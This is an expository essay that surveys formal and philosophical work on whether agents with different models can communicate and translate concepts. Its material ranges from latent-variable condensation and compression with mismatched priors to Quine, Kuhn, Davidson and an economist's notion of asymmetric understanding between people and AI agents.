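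Eisenstat calls a condensation *well-separated* if, whenever two scopes differ and at least one contains more than one observable, one of them has more than m observables that the other lacks. In the dice example, any two dice share only 1,000 of their 19,000 totals, so their scopes are well-separated when m is half of a die's totals. If both agents' models are almost perfect and well-separated, their latent variables should correspond one to one. If only Ann's is well-separated, Ben's latent variables should fall into groups, one for each of hers. If neither is, each latent variable should still be determined by a small set of the other agent's.

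Eisenstat's paper proves the exact correspondence and the general bound. He has said results like these three can be proved, but has stated them only informally. The one-to-one result seems to need another condition. Suppose m is a third of a die's totals instead of half, which still leaves only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about each bias. Ben could then store a second copy of the red die's bias, with half of that die's totals as its scope. The copy would add nothing to the original, so it would cause no mediation error, and its scope would still be well-separated from the others. But Ben would have 21 latent variables for the 20 biases.

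Almost perfect condensation is also different from a low score. To look up one total from the dice, Ann has to fetch two biases, which takes nearly 2 bits more than the minimum because the total reveals so little about them. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* proves that low conditioned scores imply the conditions on recovery and mediation, but not the limit on the number of latent variables. The reverse implication requires a stronger recovery condition.

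### When concepts correspond only in groups

A random walk shows what can happen without well-separated concepts. Suppose a walker starts at 0 and moves one step up or down each second, with equal probability. The observables are the walker's positions each second for 1,000 seconds. Ann divides this period in half and uses the position at second 500 as the latent variable for the whole period. She then divides each half the same way, and so on until each interval is a single second. Ben does the same but makes his first cut at second 400. He then divides the interval from 400 to 1,000 at 700, the interval from 400 to 700 at 550, and the interval from 400 to 550 at 475.

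Both models explain the dependence between intervals exactly. Once you know the walker's position at a cut, knowing earlier positions doesn't help you predict later ones. But Ann's most general latent variable, the position at second 500, has no single counterpart among Ben's. If you estimate it without any of Ben's variables, the typical error is about 22 steps. Knowing the walker's position at Ben's cut at second 400 reduces the error to 10, and knowing the positions at his cuts at 400 and 700 reduces it to about 8. Knowing the positions at his cuts at 475 and 550 reduces it to about 4.

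A few of Ben's concepts therefore approximately determine Ann's, and the estimate improves as he adds finer ones. At each stage, only his nearest positions before and after second 500 matter. Eisenstat expects that a few concepts will similarly determine another in other models with structure at many scales. He asks whether the result extends to the Ising model, a physics model of a magnet. Near its critical temperature, the magnet has large regions that contain smaller regions of the same shape, and physicists summarise them with averages over blocks of different sizes.

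Ordinary scenes may cause the same difficulty. Suppose the observables are the colours at many points in a picture of a tree. One latent variable might describe the tree's position and overall shape, and another the shape of a branch. We can work out the tree's shape without looking at the branch if it is a twig, but we may not be able to if it is a major limb, and then the theorem can't separate the concept of the tree from that of the limb. Eisenstat suspects that many visual scenes have no almost perfect condensation.

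The number of observables is also a poor measure of how much they reveal. A hundred neighbouring points show less of the tree than a hundred scattered ones. Eisenstat proposes replacing the count with a rule about how well the points cover a region. This rule would have to be chosen for each kind of data.

### Compared with natural latents

Gillen and Chiang show that any natural latent can be turned into a condensation. They give the natural latent a scope containing all the observables, then give each observable its own latent variable, which is a copy of that observable. The condensation's error is at most twice that of the natural latent. The topic in the three-word example is a natural latent.

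The three photographs show why the reverse isn't always possible. A latent variable for each coin, attached to the two photographs that show it, is a perfect condensation. The latent variables that describe more than one photograph, here all three, together mediate between the photographs, but no single photograph shows all three coins. Gillen and Chiang call such a combination a *weak* natural latent, because recovering it may require all the observables but one. It is an ordinary natural latent only if the observables have almost nothing in common beyond what all of them share.

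| | Natural latents | Perfect condensation |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | One latent variable shared by all the observables | Many latent variables, each with its own scope |
| Recovery | From each observable | From each observable in the latent variable's scope |
| Independence | Observables are independent given the latent variable | Larger scopes explain all dependence between latent variables |
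| What corresponds | The latent variables themselves | Each latent variable together with those above it |

The condensation theorem implies that two natural latents over the same observables determine each other. Gillen and Chiang point out that agreement between natural latents is, in this sense, a special case of this theorem. Eisenstat, like Wentworth and Lorell, can guarantee a correspondence only for data that has the right structure, but condensation allows different groups of observables to have different things in common.

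Both theories require the agents to have the same observables, divided in the same way, with the same probabilities. Demski notes that the variables needn't be directly observable, and that the agents need only agree that the variables exist, not on their values. But Gillen and Chiang say the resulting concepts are more accurately "inter-subjective" than objective, because the result depends on the agents having similar observations and sharing other assumptions.

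### Does real data have this structure?

Eisenstat's paper doesn't explain how to find a good condensation. Kirchner tried to find one using features extracted from the internal activity of language models. He treated each position in a short sequence as an observable, and defined each feature's scope as the positions it was correlated with. Most of the features came from a *sparse autoencoder* or from principal component analysis. A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activity using features, only a few of which are active at a time, while principal component analysis finds the directions in which the activity varies most.

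On artificial data with seven known shared concepts, the sparse autoencoder's features achieved 86% of the possible improvement over storing each position separately. They also did best on the openings of children's stories, where the top feature detected variants of "once upon a time". Principal components did better when the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared earlier in the sequence. Kirchner had limited each method to four yes-or-no features. Each of the autoencoder's features detected a single word, while the principal components divided all 50 words into broad groups.

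On random passages from the web, no method improved on separate storage by more than about 0.1 bits. The passages may still have had shared concepts. The fifth word of one passage has no particular connection with the fifth word of another, so a concept attached to fixed positions may have had little to describe. Kirchner suggests using phrases or clauses as the observables instead.

These experiments show that the score can distinguish better from worse ways of organising data, but Kirchner did not test whether two models with good scores have corresponding concepts. He proposes training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing their features and scopes.

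## What can be communicated when the agents have learned from different data?

Natural latents and condensation guarantee a translation only if the agents give the same probability to every combination of observations. Agents who learned from different records often don't, even if all the records are accurate.

Half of the trees in a large orchard carry a virus that nobody can see. A tree with the virus has a 0.9 probability of yellow leaves and, independently, a 0.9 probability of small fruit. For a tree without the virus, both probabilities are 0.1. Ann has long records of both traits for each tree. Ben has one large survey of leaves and another of fruit, but they covered different trees, so he treats the two traits as independent.

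Ann and Ben both give each trait a probability of 0.5, and this can be common knowledge between them. Then they learn that a particular tree has yellow leaves. Ann now gives the virus a probability of 0.9, so her probability of small fruit rises to

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Ben stays at 0.5. They agreed about each trait but not about how the traits go together.

| Leaves and fruit | Ann's probability | Ben's probability |
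|---|---|---|
| Yellow leaves, small fruit | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Yellow leaves, normal fruit | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Green leaves, small fruit | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Green leaves, normal fruit | 0.41 | 0.25 |

More surveys of the same kind wouldn't help Ben, because his data would look the same whether trees with yellow leaves always had small fruit or never did.

### Why this doesn't contradict Aumann

The table lists the same four states for both agents but two different priors, so Aumann's theorem doesn't apply. The agents agreed on 0.5 because both sets of records were accurate about each trait.

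Ben might instead think every possible degree of overlap between the traits is equally likely. His probability of small fruit on a tree with yellow leaves is still 0.5, but it is now an average over those possibilities. If he knows that Ann has long records of both traits, he can infer the true overlap from her 0.82, and he moves to 0.82 too. Here they can share a prior over the possible overlaps and treat their records as private information, so the theorem applies. But if Ben is certain that the traits are independent, he expects Ann to say 0.5, and he can only conclude from her 0.82 that she has made a mistake.

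Even the open-minded Ben has learned only how one trait predicts another. If Ann says "this tree has the virus", he still can't interpret her, because no set of his states corresponds to that claim. He therefore has no probability for it to compare with hers.

### The cost of sending a concept

Suppose the virus affects twenty traits in the same way, and Ben has a separate survey for each. Ann could send him her records, the probability that each pair of traits occurs together, or a description of the virus. Twenty traits form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. The description needs 41 numbers, one for how common the virus is and two for each trait (its probability with and without the virus). The table assumes that Ann has records of 1,000 trees and uses seven bits for each probability, which is enough for two decimal places.

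| What Ann sends | Size | What Ben still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Her records | 20,000 bits | Find the pattern himself |
| 190 pairwise probabilities | 1,330 bits | Work out what three or more traits imply together |
| The concept, in 41 numbers | 287 bits | Trust that Ann has the right concept |

The pairwise probabilities don't determine how likely a third trait is given two others. If Ben sees a tree with yellow leaves and small fruit, the correct probability of a third trait is 0.89, but the pairwise probabilities are consistent with anything from 0.78 to 1. If he guesses that a single yes-or-no factor explains everything, he can use them to work out all of the 41 numbers except how common the factor is, which he can only narrow to between 39% and 61% of trees.

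Ann can send the concept in even fewer bits because Ben already knows the overall frequency of each trait. Once she tells him how common the virus is and how often infected trees have each trait, he can work out how often healthy trees have it. She then needs to send only 21 numbers, or 147 bits.

The 41 numbers are enough only if Ann is right that the traits are independent once you know whether a tree has the virus. If a shortage of some nutrient also turned leaves yellow and made fruit small, someone could discover this from her records but not from the 41 numbers.

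Once Ben has the 41 numbers, Ann can tell him "this tree has the virus" in one bit, and he will raise his probability for each of the twenty traits from 0.5 to 0.9. The first message takes 288 bits, 287 for the concept and one for the fact, and each later message takes one bit.

### What Ben can connect the concept to

The 41 numbers describe how the virus affects the traits, but Ben may observe different things about the trees. How Ann should explain the virus to him depends on how it is related to what he observes.

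Suppose first that Ben's variables determine whether a tree has the virus. The trees came from two nurseries, and all the trees from the northern nursery are infected, while none from the southern one are. If Ben has recorded the nursery, Ann can define an infected tree as one from the northern nursery. Applying this definition to all his old surveys, he finds that 90% of the northern trees in the leaf survey had yellow leaves and 90% of those in the fruit survey had small fruit. He can work out the other numbers in the same way, so he can learn the whole concept from one sentence, provided he also knows that the traits are otherwise unrelated.

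A few examples might work as well as a definition. If Ben has 32 yes-or-no variables and knows that one of them matches the virus, five well-chosen trees that Ann has labelled "infected" or "healthy" can be enough to identify that variable. He then needs Ann's testimony about a tree only if he doesn't know which nursery it came from. But the definition relies on the link between the nursery and the virus, so it will fail once the virus spreads to a southern tree.

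Now suppose Ben's variables are only correlated with the virus. If Ann defines infected trees as those with yellow leaves, Ben will classify 10% of trees wrongly. If he can see three traits on the same tree and goes by the majority, his error rate falls to 2.8%. With all twenty traits, it falls below one in 100,000. But his surveys record only one trait per tree, so no definition can reduce his error rate below 10% in that data.

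Labelled examples are more useful in this case. If Ann labels the trees in both surveys, Ben can use one survey to estimate how often infected trees have yellow leaves and the other to estimate how often they have small fruit. The labels connect the surveys even though no tree appears in both. With 100 infected and 100 healthy trees in each survey, his estimates will typically be off by about three percentage points.

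Ben still can't check whether the traits are independent among infected trees, or among healthy ones. If he assumes they are, his probability of small fruit on a tree with yellow leaves moves to about 0.82, like Ann's. Without that assumption, the labels still raise the lowest possible value of this probability from 0 to 0.8. When Ann tells him that a new tree is infected, he can raise his probability for each trait to about 0.9.

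Finally, suppose Ben records only the height of each tree, which the virus doesn't affect. A definition in terms of leaves and fruit tells him what to look for if he can ever observe them, but he can't use it on his own data. Examples don't help at all, because the infected trees have the same heights as the healthy ones. However many labels he sees, he will guess correctly only half the time.

Ben can still remember which trees Ann called infected, adopt her probability for each tree, and repeat it to a third person who knows what the virus does. He and Ann then agree on how likely each tree is to be infected, but this doesn't improve any of his predictions about height, and nothing he sees could show him that she was wrong.

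### The cost of using the wrong model

Ann may also want to describe individual trees to Ben without explaining the virus first. A good code gives short messages to likely combinations of traits and long ones to unlikely combinations. In Ben's model, all combinations are equally likely, so a code based on it uses one bit per trait, or 2 bits per tree for two traits. A code based on the true frequencies would average about 1.68 bits per tree over many trees, because yellow leaves make small fruit likely and green leaves make it unlikely.

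The difference of 0.32 bits is the *relative entropy* of the true distribution R with respect to Ben's distribution Q. In general,

D(R‖Q) = sum over all combinations x of R(x) × log₂(R(x) / Q(x)).

Canonne, Guruswami and colleagues (2014) explain in *Communication with Imperfectly Shared Randomness* that messages drawn from R but encoded with a code designed for Q have an average length of about H(R) + D(R‖Q), where H is entropy. With twenty traits, the true entropy is about 10.4 bits and Ben's model requires 20, so his mistake adds 9.6 bits for each tree. If Ann first uses 287 bits to send the concept, she will have sent fewer bits in total after 30 trees.

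The wrong model makes the messages longer, but Ben still decodes every tree correctly because he and Ann use the same code. This requires Ann to know his model exactly.

### Compression without a common prior

People usually have only a rough idea of what their listeners expect. Juba, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *Compression without a Common Prior*, asked how short messages can be in that case. Both parties have the same set of possible meanings and the same dictionary, which lists the meanings each expression can have. The speaker's probability distribution over meanings is p and the listener's is q. The speaker doesn't know q, but knows that it is within a factor α of p for every meaning m:

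p(m)/α ≤ q(m) ≤ α × p(m).

The listener picks the meaning he considers most likely among those the dictionary allows. The speaker therefore chooses the shortest expression for which her intended meaning is, by her own estimate, more than α² times as likely as any other meaning the expression could have. For example, suppose α is 2, and she gives her intended meaning a probability of 0.5 and the next most likely meaning 0.1. The listener's probabilities are within a factor of 2 of hers, so he gives the intended meaning at least 0.25 and the other at most 0.2, and chooses correctly. Juba and colleagues treat α as a measure of how broad an audience is. A scientist can use a small α when writing for close colleagues, but needs a larger one for readers from other fields.

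The dictionary is random. For every length, each meaning has its own randomly chosen string of bits, so short strings have many meanings and long ones have few. The average message is then at most

H(p) + 2 log₂ α + 2 bits.

To see why, suppose the intended meaning has probability p(m). Fewer than α²/p(m) other meanings are likely enough to be confused with it, because otherwise their probabilities would add up to more than 1. Each additional bit of the string halves the expected number of these meanings that share it. About log₂(α²/p(m)) bits, plus up to two more on average, are therefore enough to distinguish the intended meaning from the others. Averaging over all meanings gives the bound.

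Ambiguity makes these messages short. Suppose there are a million possible meanings, the speaker's entropy is 5 bits, and α is 4. The bound is then 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 bits. If every expression had only one meaning, some meanings would need about 19 bits even in a context where the speaker was certain to choose them. In a variation of the scheme, listeners also rule out a meaning if the speaker could have expressed it with a shorter, unambiguous phrase. Juba and colleagues compare this to how people infer more from a remark than its literal meaning.

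Juba and colleagues showed that at least log₂ α extra bits are sometimes necessary, and asked whether any scheme could reach that figure. Braverman and Juba (2018), in *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding*, proved that none can if the listener must never make a mistake. For large α, the extra cost in the worst case is at least

2 log₂ α − 3 log₂ log₂ α − a constant,

so the original scheme is close to optimal.

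Their proof uses a case with roughly α² possible messages. Ann is almost certain in advance which one she will send. Ben has a list of about α messages, including that one, and considers each of them much more likely than any message not on the list. Ann doesn't know which other messages are on his list. If she used the same expression for two messages, both could be on Ben's list, and he wouldn't know which she meant. She therefore needs almost as many expressions as there are messages, which takes about log₂ α² = 2 log₂ α bits.

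Relative entropy can't account for these extra bits, since it is never more than log₂ α. It gives roughly the right number if Ann knows Ben's distribution, or if Ben can reply and tell her when to stop. Ann also needs fewer extra bits if Ben is allowed to misunderstand with some probability ε. Braverman and Juba show that log₂ α + log₂(1/ε) + 1 extra bits are then enough. For example, when α is 1,000, a scheme that never fails needs at most about 22 extra bits, and one that fails 1% of the time needs at most about 18.

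The method works poorly in the orchard. With twenty traits, Ann assigns a probability of about 6% to a tree having all of them, while Ben assigns less than one in a million. The ratio makes α about 64,000. The guarantee is then 44 bits per tree, although Ann could list the traits in 20 bits. Because α depends on the combination they disagree about most, it can be huge when one agent lacks a concept that connects many variables. The theory is more useful when people's expectations differ only slightly.

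The shared dictionary is also a strong assumption, since people with different expectations may not have identical dictionaries either. *Deterministic Compression with Uncertain Priors* (2012) calls it a major assumption and studies schemes without shared random bits. Canonne and colleagues report that in the best known schemes of that kind, the encoding length also grows, very slowly, with the number of possible messages.

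They also show that the dictionaries don't have to match perfectly. If each bit in Ben's copy has a small chance of being wrong, Ann can use longer expressions so that Ben can correct for the differences. When 5% of the bits differ, the messages need to be about 40% longer, plus a constant that depends on the required reliability.

These results concern single messages. *Signaling Under Uncertainty* (Brochhagen) models repeated conversations between agents who lack a common prior about the context, and argues that ambiguity is useful because it lets the agents adapt their use of words to each other.

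In all the versions with a dictionary, Ann can only send messages whose meanings are already in Ben's dictionary. She can tell him that a tree has yellow leaves and small fruit, but she can't tell him that it has the virus, even with a longer message, because his dictionary doesn't include that meaning.

### Communication that is judged by its results

In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011) consider a user who needs a server's help to achieve a goal but doesn't know the server's language, such as a computer that has to print a picture without knowing which format the printer accepts. A third party, the *referee*, determines from the state of the world whether the goal has been achieved. Communication succeeds if it achieves the goal, whatever either side takes the messages to mean. Goldreich and colleagues trace this idea to philosophers such as Ludwig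 Wittgenstein, who described a builder calling out "slab!" and an assistant bringing one.

Their main condition is *sensing*, the user's ability to detect whether the communication is working. Sensing must be *safe*, meaning that a user whose attempts keep failing keeps getting bad signals, and *viable*, meaning that a user with a suitable strategy eventually stops getting them. A server is *helpful* if some user could achieve the goal with it.

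Goldreich and colleagues prove that one *universal* strategy achieves the goal with every server in a class if each server is helpful to some user who also has reliable sensing. The user lists all possible strategies and tries them in order, moving on after a bad signal, so it eventually drops the bad strategies and keeps a good one. For goals that repeat forever, success means making only finitely many mistakes. Goldreich and colleagues also prove that a universal strategy is impossible without sensing for goals that the user gets only one chance to achieve.

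This method, which they call "try and check", can be slow. The number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the right strategy's position on the list, and so exponentially with the length of its description. Goldreich and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in general. For instance, a server might respond only to messages that start with a secret password. If the password has ten bits, the user may have to try all 1,024 possibilities.

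A user who has some idea of the server's language can try the likely strategies first and may avoid most of these mistakes. Shared expectations therefore still matter, but a wrong guess only delays success. Goldreich and colleagues conjecture that much faster methods exist for some natural classes of servers. They present their own method as a proof of what is possible and don't recommend using it.

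In the orchard, suppose Ann marks infected trees with a cross and healthy ones with a circle, and Ben wants to sell normal-sized fruit. In the first season, he picks only from trees with crosses, and 10% of the fruit is normal. The next season, he picks from trees with circles, and 90% is normal, so he keeps picking from those. He can now use Ann's marks for his purpose, but he doesn't know that they also predict yellow leaves, because his goal never required him to find out. If he later needed trees with green leaves, he would have to experiment again.

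If Ben could observe only the heights of trees, he would never find out whether his choice of trees was working. Even if Ann marked the trees correctly for years, he would have no reason to prefer the circles to the crosses.

### Agents with different knowledge bases

Ann may want to send Ben a body of knowledge from which he can draw conclusions. *Semantic Rate–Distortion Theory*, a preprint by Xu (2026), analyses how much the sender must communicate when both agents can make the same inferences. The sender has a finite *knowledge base* of statements about particular things. Its *core* is a subset of these statements that implies all the rest, but would no longer imply the whole knowledge base if any statement were removed from it.

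Suppose Ann's knowledge base contains two statements about each of four trees, that it has the virus and that it must be felled. Both agents know the rule that infected trees must be felled. The four statements about the virus are then the core, since the other four follow from them and the rule.

Xu supposes that the sender draws statements at random and measures errors by whether they would change what follows from the sender's whole knowledge base. The number of bits needed per statement, with no such errors, is

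P(core) × H(core),

where P(core) is the probability that the statement belongs to the core, and H(core) is the entropy of the choice among core statements. If the eight statements are equally likely, the result is 1/2 × 2 = 1 bit. Sending each statement exactly would take 3 bits.

The saving depends on a lenient measure of error. If Ann sends "tree 3 must be felled" and Ben receives "tree 1 has the virus", this doesn't count as an error, because the statement about tree 3 still follows from the rest of Ann's knowledge base. But Ben might not have the rest of her knowledge base, in which case he wouldn't learn that tree 3 must be felled.

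Xu also considers agents with different knowledge bases. They share the rules of inference, the language and the full range of statements that either could make. They differ only in which statements they hold, and the receiver can interpret a message only as one of the statements in their own knowledge base. Xu proves that the two knowledge bases match perfectly, in the sense that the same conclusions follow from both, if and only if two conditions hold:

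- The receiver can already derive every statement in the sender's core.
- The sender can derive every statement that the receiver holds.

So perfect fidelity is possible only if Ben could already work out everything Ann knows. He can then learn from her messages which statement she has in mind, but he doesn't learn any new facts.

A companion preprint, *Semantic Channel Theory* (Xu, 2026), applies this to one sender with many receivers. If a receiver lacks part of the sender's core and can't derive it, even a perfect channel won't give that receiver full fidelity. Xu checked the formulas in *Semantic Rate–Distortion Theory* on artificial knowledge bases with up to 24,000 facts, but these calculations don't test how real agents communicate.

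This framework can't represent the main thing Ben lacks in the orchard, which is the general connection between the virus and the traits. Its messages are statements about particular trees, and the connection would belong to the rules of inference, which both agents have from the start. Ann could tell Ben which trees have the virus only after someone had given him those rules.

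## Could two agents' concepts be untranslatable in principle?

Ann can give Ben the concept of the virus in 41 numbers because he can build it from concepts he already has, those of leaves, fruit and probabilities. Some philosophers have argued that this can't always work, either because the listener has nothing suitable to build from, or because nothing could show that he had built the right concept. If they are right, some gaps between Ann's and Ben's concepts would remain however many messages Ann sent.

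### Too many translations

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1960 that everything a people say and do can fit several incompatible translations of their language. He imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past and a local says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit" and asks "Gavagai?" in many situations to learn when the local agrees. Suppose the local agrees exactly when he seems to see a rabbit.

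The linguist now knows when to use the sentence but not what the word refers to. Whenever a whole rabbit is in view, so are its attached parts and a brief stage of its life. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of one. The linguist could point to an ear and then to the tail and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" A "yes" seems to favour the whole animal. But the words the linguist took for "the same" might mean "part of the same animal", and then the speaker would also say yes if "gavagai" meant "rabbit part". The linguist can offset a change in the translation of one word by changing the translation of another.

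Quine claims that two translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, yet translate countless sentences in ways that nobody would call equivalent. The manuals have the least room to differ over sentences that people use in direct response to what they observe, and more room over theoretical sentences.

Quine's rabbit example doesn't undermine Aumann's theorem. "There is a rabbit here" is true in the same states as "there is an attached rabbit part here", so the linguist and the speaker give probabilities to the same event under either translation. Rival translations of theoretical sentences would be a more serious problem, because Ann could match her probability to Ben's when the two probabilities were for different events, and nothing he said would reveal the mistake. The rabbit example doesn't show that this happens, and even if Quine is right, the linguist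 ends up with a translation that works.

### Kinds that don't match

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, argued that some terms have no translation. He and Paul Feyerabend both called theories "incommensurable" in 1962. Kuhn later recalled that they noticed words such as "force", "mass" and "element" often changed their meaning when scientists changed theories. Each claimed that nobody could define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other.

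Kuhn's later version of incommensurability is narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, it concerns small groups of terms that people define through one another. Translation between such groups fails when two theories sort the same objects into kinds that overlap without either containing the other. For example, ancient astronomers counted the Sun, the Moon and Mars as planets, but not the Earth, while Copernicus's followers counted the Earth and Mars, but not the Sun or the Moon.

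A modern astronomer could define the ancient word "planet" by listing the Sun, the Moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. She could use the list to work out which of the seven an ancient text was about. But the list doesn't show why those seven belong together, or whether a newly discovered body would count as a planet. "A body that moves against the stars" would be a better definition, but to find it she would have to learn how the ancients used the word.

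Kuhn (1982), in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, calls this kind of learning *interpretation* and distinguishes it from translation. A translator replaces the old sentences with sentences in the present language, while an interpreter learns the old terms, as someone might learn a foreign language without translating it into their own. Kuhn holds that historians can and must interpret older theories, but can't translate some of the essential terms and don't need to. He objects that a translation made with Quine's manuals only has to preserve what the terms refer to, a test that the list of seven bodies would pass.

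*The evolving notion and role of Kuhn's incommensurability thesis* (Marcum, 2015) describes how Kuhn came to see such differences as a normal part of scientific progress, in which specialties multiply and each develops a vocabulary that isolates it from the others.

This isolation needn't prevent two people from agreeing on a probability, because Aumann's theorem doesn't depend on how they came to include the event in their models. An astronomer who has learned the ancient vocabulary can say how likely an ancient observer would have been to call some object a planet. Kuhn's later claim therefore rules out a complete dictionary between two theories, but allows a person to learn both.

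### Could anyone recognise an untranslatable language?

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought the idea of rival conceptual schemes was confused. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he observes that people who believe in such schemes describe them without much difficulty. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that the Hopi language couldn't be calibrated with English, then used English to convey what Hopi sentences meant. Kuhn similarly explained old science in modern terms.

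Davidson identifies a conceptual scheme with a language, or with a set of languages that people can translate into one another. A completely different scheme would then be a language of which we couldn't translate any significant part, and we would need a reason to think it was a language at all. The reason might be that it organises the world or people's experience, but a language can organise the world only by picking out things in it, just as you can organise a closet only by arranging the things inside. If we can tell which things the language picks out, we already share many of its concepts.

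Another answer is that the language fits the evidence. Davidson replies that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true. A different scheme would therefore have to be largely true but untranslatable, and he denies that we understand what this means. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's test for theories of truth. A theory of truth for a language must imply, for every sentence of that language, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half translates the German into a language we know. If we couldn't translate a language, we couldn't say what it would take for its sentences to be true.

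This argument is stronger against someone who claims to have found a wholly untranslatable language than against someone who claims only that one could exist. A five-year-old can't translate most of what two chemists say to each other, but the chemists are still talking. The child may learn chemistry later, so translation into the language someone has now is too strict a test. Perhaps other speakers could be as far beyond every adult as the chemists are beyond the child, with no prospect of our catching up. Davidson would say that we don't understand this suggestion because we understand truth only through translation, but someone who thinks such speakers are possible would dispute that reason.

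Davidson has a different argument about partial failures of translation. Suppose you and a friend see a ketch, a kind of two-masted sailing boat, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." She may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or she may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You can't work out what she means without assuming something about what she believes, or the other way round. Davidson concludes that an interpreter has to begin by assuming that the speaker is right about most things. The interpreter can then identify differences against that background, but no general principle determines whether a particular difference is one of concepts or of beliefs.

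Davidson thinks this defeats the idea of different schemes even when translation fails only in part. But he accepts that one language may have a simple term for a set of things that another language has no term for, and that we can understand such failures when they are local. Kuhn's later claim depends only on local failures like these. Davidson's argument shows that we couldn't discover that others had radically different concepts, but it doesn't rule out a small group of terms with no equivalents. He also sets aside cases where translation works in only one direction, as it does between the baker's mills and flour.

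His point about beliefs and concepts still matters for agreement. In the formal models, an economist writes down the states first and the probabilities afterwards, so it is always clear whether two agents differ in their states or in their probabilities. In conversation, people hear only the final probability. When Ben misheard the rules of the ticket draw and said 1/4 while Ann said 1/2, nobody could tell from the numbers alone whether he had a different event in mind or a different prior.

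Klein and Kracht's *Notes on Disagreement* shows how people can resolve a difference in meaning. John says that peak oil, the year when world oil production reached its maximum, was 2006. Marcus disagrees and shows him figures with higher production in 2008 and 2009. John replies that the figures include natural gas liquids and other unconventional oil, while he meant only conventional oil. Marcus hadn't known about this distinction, but now he can check whether John was right about conventional oil.

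They discovered the difference only because they disagreed. Suppose Marcus had said instead that peak oil certainly didn't happen in 2008. John would have accepted this, even though production peaked in 2008 in Marcus's figures, which counted every kind of oil. Marcus would have been wrong in his own sense of "oil" but right in John's, and neither would have noticed. Two agents can likewise announce the same probability for a sentence while meaning different events by it.

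### Knowledge that requires experience

John could explain conventional oil in a minute, but he might have had more trouble explaining a taste. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist called Mary who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she finally sees something red, she seems to learn something her books couldn't teach her, namely what red looks like.

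Lewis (1988) argues in *What Experience Teaches* that when Jackson's colour scientist Mary first sees red, she gains an ability and doesn't learn a new fact. To know what an experience is like is to be able to remember, imagine and recognise it. Elsewhere, Lewis compared this to a machine that recognises patterns by matching them to templates. The machine may store a full description of a pattern it has never met, but if it can't turn descriptions into templates, it can't use that information to recognise the pattern.

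If Lewis is right, seeing red doesn't by itself rule out any state that Mary's books had left open, so she could already represent every event that people outside the room can. Her new ability may still give her information later. Once someone tells her which colour is red, she can distinguish a red card from a green one by looking, which makes her partition finer.

*Lewis on Materialism and Experience* (2015) considers the objection that knowing how to do something is itself a kind of knowledge of facts, in which case Mary's new ability might involve learning a new fact. The chapter suggests that Lewis could answer this. In *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, Schwarz thinks most writers misread Lewis as denying that any knowledge of facts is involved, when he was using "information" in a special sense.

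L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that such experiences cause a problem for rational choice. One of her examples, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science repeats, is tasting durian, a strong-smelling fruit. You can't learn from other people's descriptions what it tastes like or how much you would value the taste. Paul limits her argument to new kinds of experience, since otherwise eating any new apple would count. She concludes that you can't rationally decide whether to have a transformative experience by judging in advance what it would feel like and how good it would be.

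But people can agree on some probabilities without having had the experience. Suppose Ann has eaten durian and Ben hasn't. If she tells him that 70% of people with his tastes enjoy it, he can assign a probability of 0.7 to enjoying it too. He understands what he is predicting, although he can't imagine the flavour.

Ben may not be entirely ignorant of durian's flavour either. Cath, in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, argues that knowledge of what something is like comes in degrees, so Paul's argument may use the phrase in two senses. Perhaps Ben has to taste durian to know exactly what it is like, but needs only rougher knowledge to make his decision. *Knowing what it's like* (2023) similarly argues that Lewis, who never tasted Vegemite, still knew approximately what it was like.

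Ben's lack of experience limits what Ann can tell him, but he can also acquire the concept by eating some durian. Someone born without a sense of taste couldn't acquire it this way.

### Asymmetric understanding

In most of these cases, each side starts out equally unable to understand the other. The economist Markus Brunnermeier writes about a one-way gap in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), a working paper for the central bankers' symposium at Jackson Hole. He distinguishes *asymmetric information*, where one party knows something the other doesn't but both describe the world in the same way, from *asymmetric understanding*, where one party can't interpret the other's decision rule in the concepts she has. He thinks that AI agents, meaning AI systems that people authorise to act for them, could put people in the position of the party who can't understand.

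He defines understanding relative to a question. An agent understands a phenomenon if no correct, more detailed account of it would change the agent's answer by more than an agreed tolerance. The question also specifies which interventions the answer must cover. In symbols, the agent's representation M must satisfy

|a(M, i) − a(M′, i)| ≤ ε

for every correct refinement M′ and every intervention i that the question covers. Here a is the answer and ε is the tolerance.

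Brunnermeier's example is aspirin, which went on sale in 1899. Scientists didn't have a deeper account of how it works until 1971, and that account didn't change how doctors prescribed it. By his definition, society already understood aspirin for the purpose of prescribing it.

The earlier seed example shows how someone can understand one question but not another. Ann, who considers only warmth, says that seeds germinate in half of all warm plots, and this figure would stay the same if she added moisture to her model. But if asked what will happen after a farmer waters every warm plot, she will still say half, when in fact all the seeds will germinate.

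Two parties have *shared understanding* if each can translate the other's categories and claims about causes well enough to evaluate them. If this is also common knowledge, they have *common understanding*, which Brunnermeier identifies as the usual starting point in economics. It is close to what Aumann's model takes for granted. Understanding is asymmetric, for a given class of questions, when two conditions hold:

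- One party understands how the other will respond to the relevant situations and interventions.
- The other party's best available representation of the first fails the test above, so she systematically misreads it.

Brunnermeier gives several reasons to think that AI agents could meet these conditions. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, which gives them an unusually broad basis for predicting people. Other systems learn by playing against themselves and can find strategies that no person has shown them. People have difficulty reading the systems' decision rules because training produces these rules and nobody writes them down. Engineers can record every calculation a network makes and still be unable to explain its decision in human terms. If they ask the system for its reasons, they get another output, which may not describe what caused the decision.

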